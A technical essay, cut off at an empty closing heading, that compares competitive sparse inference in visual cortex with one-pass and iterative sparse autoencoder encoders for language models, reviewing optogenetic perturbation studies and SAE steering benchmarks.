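Since the LCA reaches its answer gradually, the competition might be visible in the timing of responses. Suppose both units in the two-unit example start at rest and the input appears suddenly. The second unit crosses the threshold soon after the first, because the first has not yet had time to inhibit it. The second unit's activity peaks at about 0.28 after 1.4 time constants, then declines, and reaches zero only after about 11 time constants.

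Zhu and Rozell give 10 to 100 milliseconds as the physiological range for the membrane time constant. The second unit would then take between 110 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds to fall silent. The upper end is much longer than the simulated fixations of about 350 milliseconds in Vinje and Gallant's movies, so the eyes could move before the competition finished. Measurements of sparseness during natural viewing may therefore come from a network that is still settling.

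A burst of activity followed by a decline is only weak evidence for iterative inference, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Neurons adapt, synapses weaken with use, inhibition arrives late because it passes through an extra cell, and feedback from higher areas takes time. The absence of a visible decline would not rule out iterative inference either, because a fast network could settle before the experimenter's first time window ended. The final response is weak evidence either way, since many processes could produce the same activities.

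The LCA does make more specific predictions about timing. While two units are both active, the difference between them approaches its final value with a time constant of $\tau/(1-G)$, where $\tau$ is the basic time constant and $G$ is the units' overlap. This equals $2\tau$ for an overlap of 0.5 and $5\tau$ for an overlap of 0.8, so competition between very similar neurons should take longest to resolve. Adaptation in single cells gives no reason to expect this relationship. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects and predicts laminar neural dynamics* (2019) also predicts how activity should develop in different layers of cortex.

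Testing such predictions requires recording simultaneously from a suppressed neuron and its likely competitors. The competitors should have overlapping receptive fields and account for the image better, and their activity should rise before the suppressed neuron's activity falls. A third group of neurons could also produce this pattern by driving both changes, so the stronger test is to silence the competitors, for example with light, and see whether the suppressed neuron recovers.

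## One-pass and iterative inference of features in language models

In the sparse coding model of V1, units compete until their activities settle, whereas a standard SAE computes its latents in a single pass. The single pass is much faster, but it can produce the wrong latents even when the SAE has learned exactly the right dictionary. The language model itself may or may not be able to resolve competition between overlapping features. If it can't, a better encoder might find features that the model can't use.

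### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, using unit vectors $\mathbf{d}_1$, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, so that $\mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3$. Suppose also that only one feature is active at a time, with strength $a > 0$. The angle of the activation vector then identifies the active feature, and its length equals $a$.

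A one-layer ReLU encoder cannot solve it. Latent 2 has the activity $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$, and it must stay silent whenever feature 1 or feature 3 is active:

$$a\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_1+b\le 0,\qquad a\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_3+b\le 0$$

This holds at very small strengths only if $b$ is zero or negative, and at very large strengths only if $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_3$ are also zero or negative. But $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_2$ is the sum of those two, so any weights and bias that meet these conditions also leave latent 2 inactive on its own feature.

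A jump threshold helps over a limited range of feature strengths. A JumpReLU latent outputs its drive unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. If latent 2 uses $\mathbf{d}_2$ as its encoder direction, its drive is $a$ for feature 2 and $a/2$ for the others. With a threshold of 0.6, it outputs the correct strength for feature 2 above 0.6 and outputs zero for the other features up to a strength of 1.2. No other encoder direction can extend this range beyond a factor of two, because the drive from feature 2 always equals the sum of the drives from features 1 and 3 at the same strength.

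A minimum-L1 search has no such limit. It finds the set of nonnegative weights with the smallest sum that rebuilds the activation exactly. When feature 2 is active, replacing an amount $t$ of latent 2 with $t$ of latent 1 and $t$ of latent 3 would raise the sum from $a$ to $a+t$, so the search uses latent 2 alone. When feature 1 or 3 is active, only one set of weights rebuilds the activation exactly.

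The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) finds the same latent because its inhibition grows with the input. If feature 1 is active and the threshold is $\lambda$, latent 1 settles at $a-\lambda$. Latent 2's state is then $a/2-(a-\lambda)/2=\lambda/2$, which is below the threshold however strong the input is.

The search succeeds here because we assume that only one feature is active. If features 1 and 3 were active together at equal strength, the activation would be the same as that of feature 2, and the search would give the wrong answer. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ also solves the example at every strength because it compares the latents with one another, but it would miss a feature whenever two were active.

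### The amortisation gap

An SAE encoder amortises inference, meaning that it learns one mapping for all inputs instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each. The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that it cannot be zero under the following conditions:

- There are $N$ features, and any combination of up to $K$ of them can be active, where $K$ is at least 2.
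- A linear map compresses them into $M$ dimensions, with $M$ smaller than $N$ but at least $K\log(N/K)$.
- The map roughly preserves the lengths of sparse combinations, so different sparse codes give different activations.
- The encoder is a single linear map followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU.

Compressed sensing guarantees that exact recovery is possible in this setting, but the encoder can't achieve it. The proof is easiest to see with three directions 120 degrees apart, which sum to zero. To read feature 1 correctly both alone and alongside either of the others, features 2 and 3 must contribute nothing to latent 1. But the first direction is minus the sum of the other two, so feature 1 then contributes nothing either. In general, reading $N$ features without interference requires $N$ independent directions, and the activation has only $M$.

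This worst-case result means that some allowed combinations must be misread, but they could be rare. It is compatible with earlier theorems that, as O'Neill and Klindt point out, guarantee success on most inputs if codes are drawn at random and the encoder starts near the true dictionary.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, extend the argument to any nonlinearity. They consider features that are on or off, with random noise added to the activation. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no single projection of the activation is enough to calculate the exact probability that the feature is on. The evidence from one part of the activation depends on the other parts, as in explaining away. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't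 cover TopK SAEs, whose latents compete.

### Four encoders compared

To measure the gap, O'Neill and Klindt compared four methods on synthetic data, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time:

- a standard SAE;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer to the encoder;
- sparse coding, which optimises the weights separately for each input while also learning the dictionary;
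- an SAE with inference-time optimisation, which keeps the dictionary of a trained SAE but optimises the weights for each new input.

They scored recovery by matching learned features with true ones and averaging the absolute correlations. When the methods had the true dictionary, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and inference-time optimisation starting from the SAE's output scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the activities more than 10% better than the others. Inference-time optimisation no longer had a clear advantage over the SAE whose dictionary it used, so better inference helped most when the dictionary was also good.

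The extra computation needed for training was modest. MLPs of different widths all overtook the SAE's best score at about the same total computation, and sparse coding used about as much as an MLP with 256 hidden units. At inference, however, O'Neill and Klindt's formulas imply that, for activations of realistic size, one step of per-input optimisation takes about as much computation as a complete SAE pass, so 100 steps take about 100 times as much.

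They also trained an SAE and an MLP encoder on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. Each had 16,896 latents and an L0 of about 40. The MLP's reconstruction error was 5.1% of the error from always predicting the mean, and the SAE's was 6.2%. GPT-4 wrote labels for 200 random latents from each and used them to predict activity on new examples. The MLP's latents were at least as interpretable as the SAE's. In a later version of the study, with Alim Gumran as a third author, the median F1 score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the LCA.

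A stronger encoder therefore doesn't have to produce less interpretable latents, and the LCA's score shows that competition doesn't automatically make latents more interpretable. But these scores can't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry about recovering information that the language model can't use, because a label can describe a latent's activity accurately whether or not the model uses the corresponding feature.

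### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is the iterative method researchers have tried most often in recent SAEs. It selects the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into an SAE, the MP-SAE, to capture hierarchies in which features at different levels point in perpendicular directions while those at the same level may overlap. On synthetic hierarchies, the MP-SAE preserved this structure better than standard SAEs did. Users can also let it select more latents after training, and no step increases the reconstruction error.

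Unlike the LCA, basic matching pursuit does not revise earlier choices when it makes a new one. Suppose feature 1 in the three-vector example is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.8. Matching pursuit selects latent 1 first, but at strength 1.4, because feature 2 points partly in the same direction. The remainder then lies exactly halfway between the directions of features 2 and 3, so latents 2 and 3 tie for the next choice. A minimum-L1 search finds both active features with the correct strengths.

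Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At the same L0, they reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes. But they were worse at identifying known concepts from 1 or 16 latents, and much worse on absorption. Training took around 24 hours, compared with about 2 for a one-pass SAE. Chanin does not recommend MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work, though he calls the comparison non-rigorous.

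The absorption result is expected from explaining away. In the earlier "lion" example, matching pursuit selects the specific latent, which reconstructs the activation completely, so nothing remains to activate the general "starts with L" latent. The LCA would also keep the general latent inactive. A one-pass encoder has to learn not to activate it on "lion", whereas competition between latents prevents this automatically. Both iterative methods infer the correct latents for the dictionary they are given, so the error is in the dictionary.

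More expressive encoders can also use overlap between features to fit the activations without learning the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported this for MP-SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where explained variance rose with superposition while recovery of the true features fell.

Other 2025 and 2026 work uses pursuit methods mainly to save training or storage. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from stored activations, adding those that the dictionary reconstructs worst. This takes about 1% of the usual training time and data but generally performs somewhat worse. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the selected weights after each choice, largely closes the amortisation gap for a compact SAE on larger models. Orthogonal matching pursuit processed about 13,000 tokens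 per second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder, so it is practical for analysing a saved dataset but probably not for monitoring a model in use.

### Inference and the dictionary

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the dictionary is the main problem. They trained SAEs on synthetic data and tested them on combinations of features left out of training. Then they replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, a fast iterative algorithm for minimising the sparse coding objective. With the true dictionary, FISTA predicted a feature-based label with about 97% accuracy even when there were 10,000 features. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA was not meaningfully better than the original encoder.

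Learning the dictionary along with iterative inference worked well for up to about 500 features but got worse as the number grew. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, this method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE. A probe that used the raw activations, with no dictionary, did almost as well, at 95.6%.

Vafaii and colleagues changed both the inference and the learning rule. Their model, BeFOND, has latents that are either on or off, and it replaces the encoder with repeated updates in which overlapping latents suppress one another. Its learning rule compensates for rare features providing fewer opportunities to learn. The table shows results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for dictionaries with 524,288 latents. The last column is a score from RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

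| Method | Inference | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | Selective editing |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeFOND | iterative | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Mean-field baseline | iterative | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU | one pass | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND also did better than one-pass SAEs trained on the same 50 million tokens. The best of these scored 0.774 with one latent and 0.748 on selective editing. Differences were smaller when the classifier could use five latents.

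This is the best evidence so far that explaining away can improve features from a language model. But the other iterative method did worse than the one-pass SAEs, so iteration alone doesn't explain the improvement. On synthetic data, removing the interactions between BeFOND's latents hurt recovery more as overlap increased, which suggests that the interactions contribute. The same ablation on Gemma would help show how much of the 0.827 is due to competition and how much to the learning rule.

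Earlier results were also mixed. As Vafaii and colleagues summarise them, Wenjie Sun, Di Wang and Lijie Hu found in 2026 that extra refinement improved a BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction but barely changed its ability to identify concepts. On Pythia-160M, however, iterative inference generally gave higher scores for interventions on the model. Researchers should therefore not choose an encoder by reconstruction error alone.

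### Competition inside the transformer

None of this establishes that the language model performs sparse inference. A neuron in a transformer's feedforward block takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a fixed nonlinearity, much as an SAE latent does. The neuron has no connections to others in the same layer. If features overlap, its input mixes the feature it responds to with interference from the others.

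A calculation by Barin-Pacela and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that models use an exact sparse code. They distinguish features that are linearly represented, meaning each adds its own direction to the activation, from features that are linearly accessible, meaning a linear readout can recover them. For a million features with 100 active at once, they calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,096, so it could hold features that an iterative algorithm can recover but a linear readout can't. If later layers never separated these features either, the exact sparse code would exist only in the researcher's reconstruction.

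But the model may not need exact recovery. The calculation leaves out constant factors, and a readout that only has to be right most of the time can work with fewer dimensions. Suppose that a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and that 100 are active at strength 1. The interference on each readout has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx0.16$. Simple thresholding at 0.7 would miss about 3 of the 100 active features and falsely detect about 4 of the million inactive ones. Later layers might well tolerate errors of this size, but the real error rate could be much higher, because real features vary in strength and do not have random directions.

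Models could also arrange features so that overlap does less harm. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define effective interference as the overlap between two features, multiplied by how often they are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. If strengths are all 1, two features with an overlap of 0.3 that are active together on 1% of tokens have an effective interference of 0.003, while two with an overlap of only 0.05 that are active together on half of tokens have 0.025. They found that constrained SAEs trained on Pythia-160M selectively reduce overlap between latents that are active together. This shows that such an arrangement can be measured, but the result describes the SAEs and not necessarily the features that Pythia uses.

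A third possibility is that the model suppresses interference across layers. In the three-vector example, we can write any of the allowed activations as $p\,\mathbf{d}_1+q\,\mathbf{d}_3$. The strength of feature 2 is then

$$\text{ReLU}(p)-\text{ReLU}(p-q)$$

This gives $a-a=0$ for feature 1, $a-0=a$ for feature 2 and $0-0=0$ for feature 3, at every strength. Because $p$ and $q$ are linear functions of the activation, a feedforward block with two sets of weights and a ReLU between them can compute this. The subtraction does the job of inhibition without any recurrence. (Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, but can approximate the same calculation.)

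More layers could carry out more steps of inference. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun's LISTA, published in 2010, turns each iteration of a sparse coding algorithm into a network layer, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a standard SAE encoder is equivalent to LISTA with one layer. BeFOND used ten steps at evaluation, and many language models have more than ten layers. O'Neill and Klindt think insisting on simple encoders may be too conservative, because a transformer's activations are themselves the result of several rounds of computation. These arguments show that a transformer could perform competitive inference, but they don't show that training produces it.

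Transformers contain other forms of competition. Attention weights sum to one, so tokens compete for influence, and normalisation divides the activation by a measure of its overall size. Neither mechanism selectively suppresses a feature when an overlapping one explains the same evidence.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The existing evidence is indirect. Klindt and colleagues found that a vision transformer's activation for an image of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its activations for the two separately. That fits linear superposition, but it doesn't test explaining away, because an elephant and a ball are not rival explanations for the same part of an image. BeFOND's selective editing scores suggest that competition in the encoder can find directions that affect the model's behaviour, but the model could use those directions without inferring them by competition.

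A more direct test would run one-pass and iterative inference with the same dictionary and collect the tokens where only one method marks a feature as active. Researchers could then check which method better predicts how later layers respond to that feature. If one-pass inference predicts better, the iterative method is probably separating features that the model does not separate. If iterative inference predicts better, and by a larger margin in later layers, the model is probably separating the overlapping features itself.

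Researchers could also add a small, fixed amount of feature B's direction to the activation and measure the effect on later layers. If the model explains away, this effect should be smaller when a feature A that overlaps with B is already present and accounts for the added amount. An important control is to repeat the test with a feature as strong as A that doesn't overlap with B, since normalisation alone could weaken the effect. Removing the later components that suppress B should then restore the effect.

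### Whether to require lateral inhibition

Requiring lateral inhibition within a layer of a language model would be a mistake. It is reasonable to test for it in cortex because the sparse coding model predicts it and cortical circuits have the recurrent connections to implement it. A transformer layer lacks those connections by design, so every transformer would fail the test, whatever its features were like. The two-layer solution to the three-vector example also shows that a feedforward network can reach the same answer without recurrent connections.

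The evidence needed depends on the claim. The claim that a model stores sparse features in superposition doesn't cover how the model reads them, so it doesn't need evidence of competition. If researchers claim that the model uses those features as separate variables, they should measure leakage, which is how strongly an active feature triggers the later effects of an overlapping feature that is absent. Low leakage would support this claim whether it comes from tolerable overlap or from suppression across layers. Only the stronger claim that the model performs sparse inference, as the 1996 model does, requires evidence of explaining away, which may come from any depth in the network.

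## Perturbation experiments in cortex and in language models

To test directly whether neurons compete, researchers can change one neuron's activity and measure how the others respond. Neuroscientists can now do this to single neurons in awake animals. Interpretability researchers can do it far more precisely to any latent of a language model, but they mostly use it to check whether a latent's effects match its label.

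### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In cortex, researchers perturb neurons with two-photon optogenetics. They use a virus to make neurons produce a channel that opens in response to light, letting in current that makes the cell fire. An infrared laser opens the channel only where two photons arrive almost simultaneously. This happens almost only at the laser's focus, so researchers can target one cell among its neighbours. They use a second laser to record the other cells by calcium imaging.

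For this experiment, sparse coding predicts that stimulating a neuron will suppress similarly tuned neurons most. In the LCA, the inhibition a unit sends to another is proportional to its activity and to their overlap. If stimulation raises a unit's activity by 0.1, the unit sends 0.08 of extra inhibition to one with an overlap of 0.8 and only 0.01 to one with an overlap of 0.1. However, stimulation might instead excite similarly tuned neurons, because excitatory neurons in mouse V1 connect more often and more strongly when their tuning is similar.

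Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, tested these predictions in the upper layers of V1 in awake mice. They put the light-sensitive channel in only about 20–60 neurons per 0.3 square millimetres of cortex, all of them excitatory. They measured each neuron's tuning with moving gratings, then stimulated one neuron at a time while showing faint gratings (10% contrast). Each stimulation added about six spikes in a quarter of a second, which kept activity within normal levels.

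The main risk is that the laser also activates cells next to the target. Chettih and Harvey therefore excluded all neurons within 25 micrometres of the target, because isolated cells did not respond significantly to light aimed further away than that. They also interleaved control trials in which they aimed the laser at sites with no light-sensitive cell.

Chettih and Harvey stimulated 518 neurons and 295 control sites, which gave 153,689 pairs of a stimulated and a recorded neuron. On average, stimulating a neuron suppressed the others. It tended to excite neurons less than 70 micrometres away, suppressed neurons most at about 110 micrometres, and had no net effect beyond 300 micrometres. After accounting for distance and shared random fluctuations, they found that neurons with similar tuning suppressed each other more than neurons with different tuning did, as sparse coding predicts.

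These effects are small. Stimulating one neuron changed another's activity by about 2% of its normal variation between trials. The researchers repeated each pairing 150–200 times, but estimated that they would need about 2,500 repeats for the signal from a single pair to equal the noise. The results are therefore averages over many pairs and do not identify which neurons compete.

When the grating matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, the other neurons' response to that orientation fell by about 2%, and so did the accuracy of a decoder that read the orientation from their activity. Extra spikes from a neuron that prefers the stimulus thus made the other neurons represent it slightly less well, as expected if neurons compete rather than amplify each other's responses.

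Two details fit the LCA less well. First, in the pairs whose activity was most strongly correlated, stimulating one neuron excited the other. Under the LCA, these neurons should suppress each other most, because they probably have the most similar receptive fields. Chettih and Harvey speculate that small pools of neurons may compete with each other, with excitation inside each pool. Second, suppression depended on similarity in preferred orientation but not detectably on similarity in preferred spatial frequency, although both affect how much two receptive fields overlap.

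### Stimulating groups of neurons

In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) used patterned light to stimulate groups of 1 to 100 excitatory neurons that preferred the same orientation, while the mouse looked at a grey screen. They tested more than 1,000 groups in 15 mice. To measure the effect, they trained a decoder to identify the orientation of real gratings from the activity of neurons they did not stimulate, then applied it to the activity of those same neurons during stimulation.

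Stimulating one or two neurons made the decoder's output match the neurons' preferred orientation less often than chance, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it match more often. The result for large groups is secure because it comes from 645 groups in all 15 mice. The result for small groups comes from only 22 groups in 7 mice (p = 0.033), and it appeared only in the activity pattern that the decoder uses. The average responses of similarly and differently tuned neurons did not differ significantly.

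"Enhancement" by large groups is also relative, because groups of every size reduced the average activity of the surrounding excitatory neurons. Large groups had a weaker suppressive effect on neurons that shared their preferred orientation than on neurons that preferred the perpendicular one, which made the shared orientation stand out.

The suppression seems to come mainly from somatostatin (SST) interneurons, a common type of inhibitory cell. Stimulating excitatory neurons activated SST cells, especially those with the same preferred orientation. When Ogando and colleagues stimulated about 10 SST cells that shared a preference, excitatory neurons with that preference became less active than others did. Parvalbumin cells, another common inhibitory type, became less active when the researchers stimulated excitatory neurons, whatever their tuning.

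This is some of the matched inhibition that the LCA requires. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues had noted that inhibitory neurons in mouse V1 are only weakly matched to their targets, though this generalisation may hide differences between cell types. The matching that Ogando and colleagues found is also weak. The correlation between difference in tuning and response had a magnitude of only about 0.035 from excitatory to SST cells and 0.019 in the other direction. Noise in the individual measurements lowers these figures, so the true relationship is probably stronger, but SST cells clearly don't restrict their inhibition to close competitors.

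In another experiment, the researchers stimulated SST cells while the mouse viewed gratings. When the SST cells preferred the orientation on the screen, the decoder's error fell by about 27% (p = 0.04). The inhibition reduced the evidence in the population's activity for orientations 45 degrees away, which were the most likely wrong answers, and left the evidence for the correct orientation about the same. Ogando and colleagues reasonably interpret this as explaining away.

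The effect of stimulating neurons also depends on their position. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* reports that stimulating a group of neurons in mice suppressed all cells more than 30 micrometres away and excited closer cells with similar tuning. Closer cells with different tuning became less active when the group was compact and more active when it was spread out.

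### Changes with contrast

In mouse V1, neurons with different preferred orientations are mixed together, but in ferrets, cats and monkeys, neighbouring neurons tend to share a preference, so competition between similar neurons might work differently. Kong, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus-dependent network interactions*, stimulated single excitatory neurons in ferret V1 while showing gratings at two contrasts. The overall effect was again suppression, but at low contrast, nearby neurons whose activity tended to fluctuate together excited each other. At high contrast, suppression dominated at all distances, and this change accompanied better decoding of the grating's direction.

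A 2026 abstract from the same project, *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, reports that network models reproduce the switch when the coupling between excitatory and inhibitory cells is stronger than the coupling among excitatory cells. The models predicted that stimulating inhibitory cells would cause strong suppression, and experiments confirmed it. Both ferret reports are conference abstracts, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

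The switch from amplification to suppression is itself plausible. Kong and colleagues cite the stabilised supralinear network, a theory in which neurons respond more and more steeply as their input grows. Excitatory neurons can amplify each other's activity when input is weak, but as input gets stronger, inhibitory feedback grows faster and holds activity down. An animal could benefit from both effects, because a faint image needs amplification, while a clear one leaves more room to suppress rival interpretations.

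### Competition without a sparseness goal

The LCA allows some of this variation. At low contrast, more units are below threshold and already silent, so further inhibition has no visible effect on them. But an active unit never directly excites another whose element overlaps positively with its own, so the standard model doesn't explain why the effect reverses for highly correlated pairs, for larger groups and at low contrast.

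No simple rule about the amount of activity explains the reversals either. In Ogando and colleagues' experiments on mice, stimulating more neurons changed suppression into enhancement, whereas in the ferret experiments, stronger visual input changed enhancement into suppression. The experiments differ in species, visual input and the number of stimulated cells, so their results need not conflict. But they show that competition does not always take over as activity increases.

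It is also uncertain which regime applies to natural vision. Ogando and colleagues imaged about 1,400 cells per session. If 2.5% of these responded to a natural image, as in Yoshida and Ohki's mice, about 35 would be active. That is far more than the one or two cells that produced suppression when the screen was blank, although the 35 would have a range of preferred orientations. Chettih and Harvey's experiment is more relevant because they added spikes to a network already processing an image.

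Chettih and Harvey conclude that circuits in V1 suppress redundant information "to create a sparse and efficient code". Their data support the claim that suppression occurs much better than the claim about its purpose. A perturbation shows how a circuit behaves now, but circuits with other purposes can behave the same way. For example, *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* simulates their experiment in a network whose inhibitory cells adjust their connections through plasticity. After learning, stimulating one excitatory neuron suppresses similarly tuned ones, so matched inhibition is enough to reproduce the main result.

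Predictive coding can also account for suppression between matching cells. A 2026 review, *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, describes an experiment in which Fişek and colleagues stimulated neurons in a higher visual area of mice, which suppressed V1 neurons with overlapping receptive fields and excited those with slightly different ones. In *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, Sadeh and Clopath (2020) used network models to show how the effect of stimulating a neuron depends on connectivity. They found that different patterns of connections can improve the processing of natural images, so arrangements other than suppression might also be useful.

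To support the claim that cortical activity is optimized for sparseness, experimenters would have to weaken the competition between neurons and measure how sparse and how informative the activity remains. The sparse coding objective predicts that activity would become less sparse without becoming more informative. Because a general loss of inhibition would also increase activity, experimenters would need to compare the result with the effect of reducing inhibition by the same amount regardless of the neurons' tuning.

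### Ablating and steering a latent

In a language model, researchers perturb a latent by adding or removing some of its decoder direction. To set latent $i$, with activity $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, to a chosen value $\alpha$, they replace the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and let the later layers run as usual. Everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. Ablation sets $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the latent's contribution. Steering sets it to a high value, usually on every token, to push the model towards the latent's supposed meaning. For example, someone might raise a "baseball" latent and then ask the model for a poem.

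Ablation and steering test different things. If ablating a latent stops the model from writing about baseball, the model was relying on that latent. If the model continues, another latent may carry the same information, which is likely when the dictionary has split a concept into many latents. Successful steering means that the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it in another way.

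An edit that changes behaviour may also change much more than the researcher intended, or use a direction that only partly matches the one the model reads. Suppose the model writes French when its activation moves along a direction $\mathbf{u}$, and a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with $\mathbf{u}$. Adding 10 units of the latent adds 5 units of $\mathbf{u}$, which may well be enough to make the model write French. It also adds about 8.7 units at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, which could affect other behaviour. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the edit changes behaviour, whether it changes only the intended behaviour, and whether the model's later layers read the edit's direction.

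### Steering compared with simple methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. They used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer and task, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for these models.

Difference-in-means is one of the simplest alternatives. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the steering direction. Methods of this kind had 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included deliberately misleading examples, such as the same word used in another sense.

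For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give zero. An edit that forces the concept into every sentence but ruins the grammar therefore scores zero. This method detects some unintended changes, but it would miss others, such as new factual errors in a fluent answer.

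Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means on both tasks. These results are a strong practical argument against steering with SAEs when labelled examples are easy to get, and Wu and colleagues generated theirs for less than a hundredth of a cent each. The results are weaker evidence about the model's features, because a latent can match a real feature even if its label is wrong.

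Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that possibility by labelling latents differently. They took posts that users had tagged by topic on 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents active mainly on posts with a particular tag. For each forum, they kept up to 50 of the best latent-tag pairs and chose a steering strength separately for each pair.

With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but prompting still worked better. Steering with 100 randomly drawn latents and their published labels gave poor results, much like those of Wu and colleagues. Poor labels and an unlucky choice of latents therefore explain much of the original failure. The 50 latents are a tiny selection from a dictionary of about 131,000, so the result shows that good latents for steering exist, but not how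 common they are.

One filter in their selection process checked in advance whether a latent affected the model's output, and removing this filter made little difference. Labels based only on when a latent is active therefore predicted its effects surprisingly well for the selected latents. Sparser SAE dictionaries (those with lower L0) steered about as well as denser ones, so a latent's success at steering is poor evidence that a very sparse description is the right one.

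Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products. They still see it as a good way for researchers to check labels, since steering a latent won't produce the output its label predicts if the label only looked right because of an idiosyncratic dataset.

Other comparisons from 2026 gave mixed results. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered a model towards six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking skills used in teaching. Adjusting sparse features scored higher on AxBench's metric than adjusting dense activations on five of the six levels, though some margins were small (0.950 against 0.907 for "understand", 1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate").

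When a model is steered into another language, the gap is reversed and much larger. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) includes results by Gurgurov and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over 32 languages. The score combines how often the model answers in the right language with how relevant its answers are.

| Steering method | Score out of 100 |
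|---|---:|
| Difference-in-means on the activations | 84.5 |
| LAPE, which edits neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE latents | 42.3 |
| PCA | 15.1 |

The same simple method scored twice as high on the activations as on the latents. According to the survey, this compares two complete procedures and doesn't isolate the cause, which could be reconstruction error, the languages in the SAE's training data or the quality of the dictionary. The procedures also edited different layers. LAPE's high score is interesting too, because LAPE edits neurons that the model already has.

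### Downstream tasks

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on SAE latents were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which learn a single direction from labelled activations. The probes did better especially on prompts unlike those in the training data. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, though it had found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

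Kenny Peng and colleagues replied later that year that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The distinction is fair, since a probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples, while an SAE can find a concept that nobody was looking for. But it doesn't fully answer the negative result. If the model represents harmful intent as a single feature and the SAE has found that feature, one latent should detect harmful intent about as well as a probe does. The negative result therefore means that either the model has no such feature or the SAE missed it.

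Detection also can't establish whether the model uses a direction. The MIB benchmark, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, comes closer because it tests how well methods locate the parts of a model that cause its answers. According to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), SAE latents did worse on MIB than distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a subspace. Researchers can swap the contents of this subspace between inputs to change the answer. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is trained to make these swaps succeed. It can also find directions that have the right effect when edited but play little part in the model's normal processing.

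### Effects predicted from the weights

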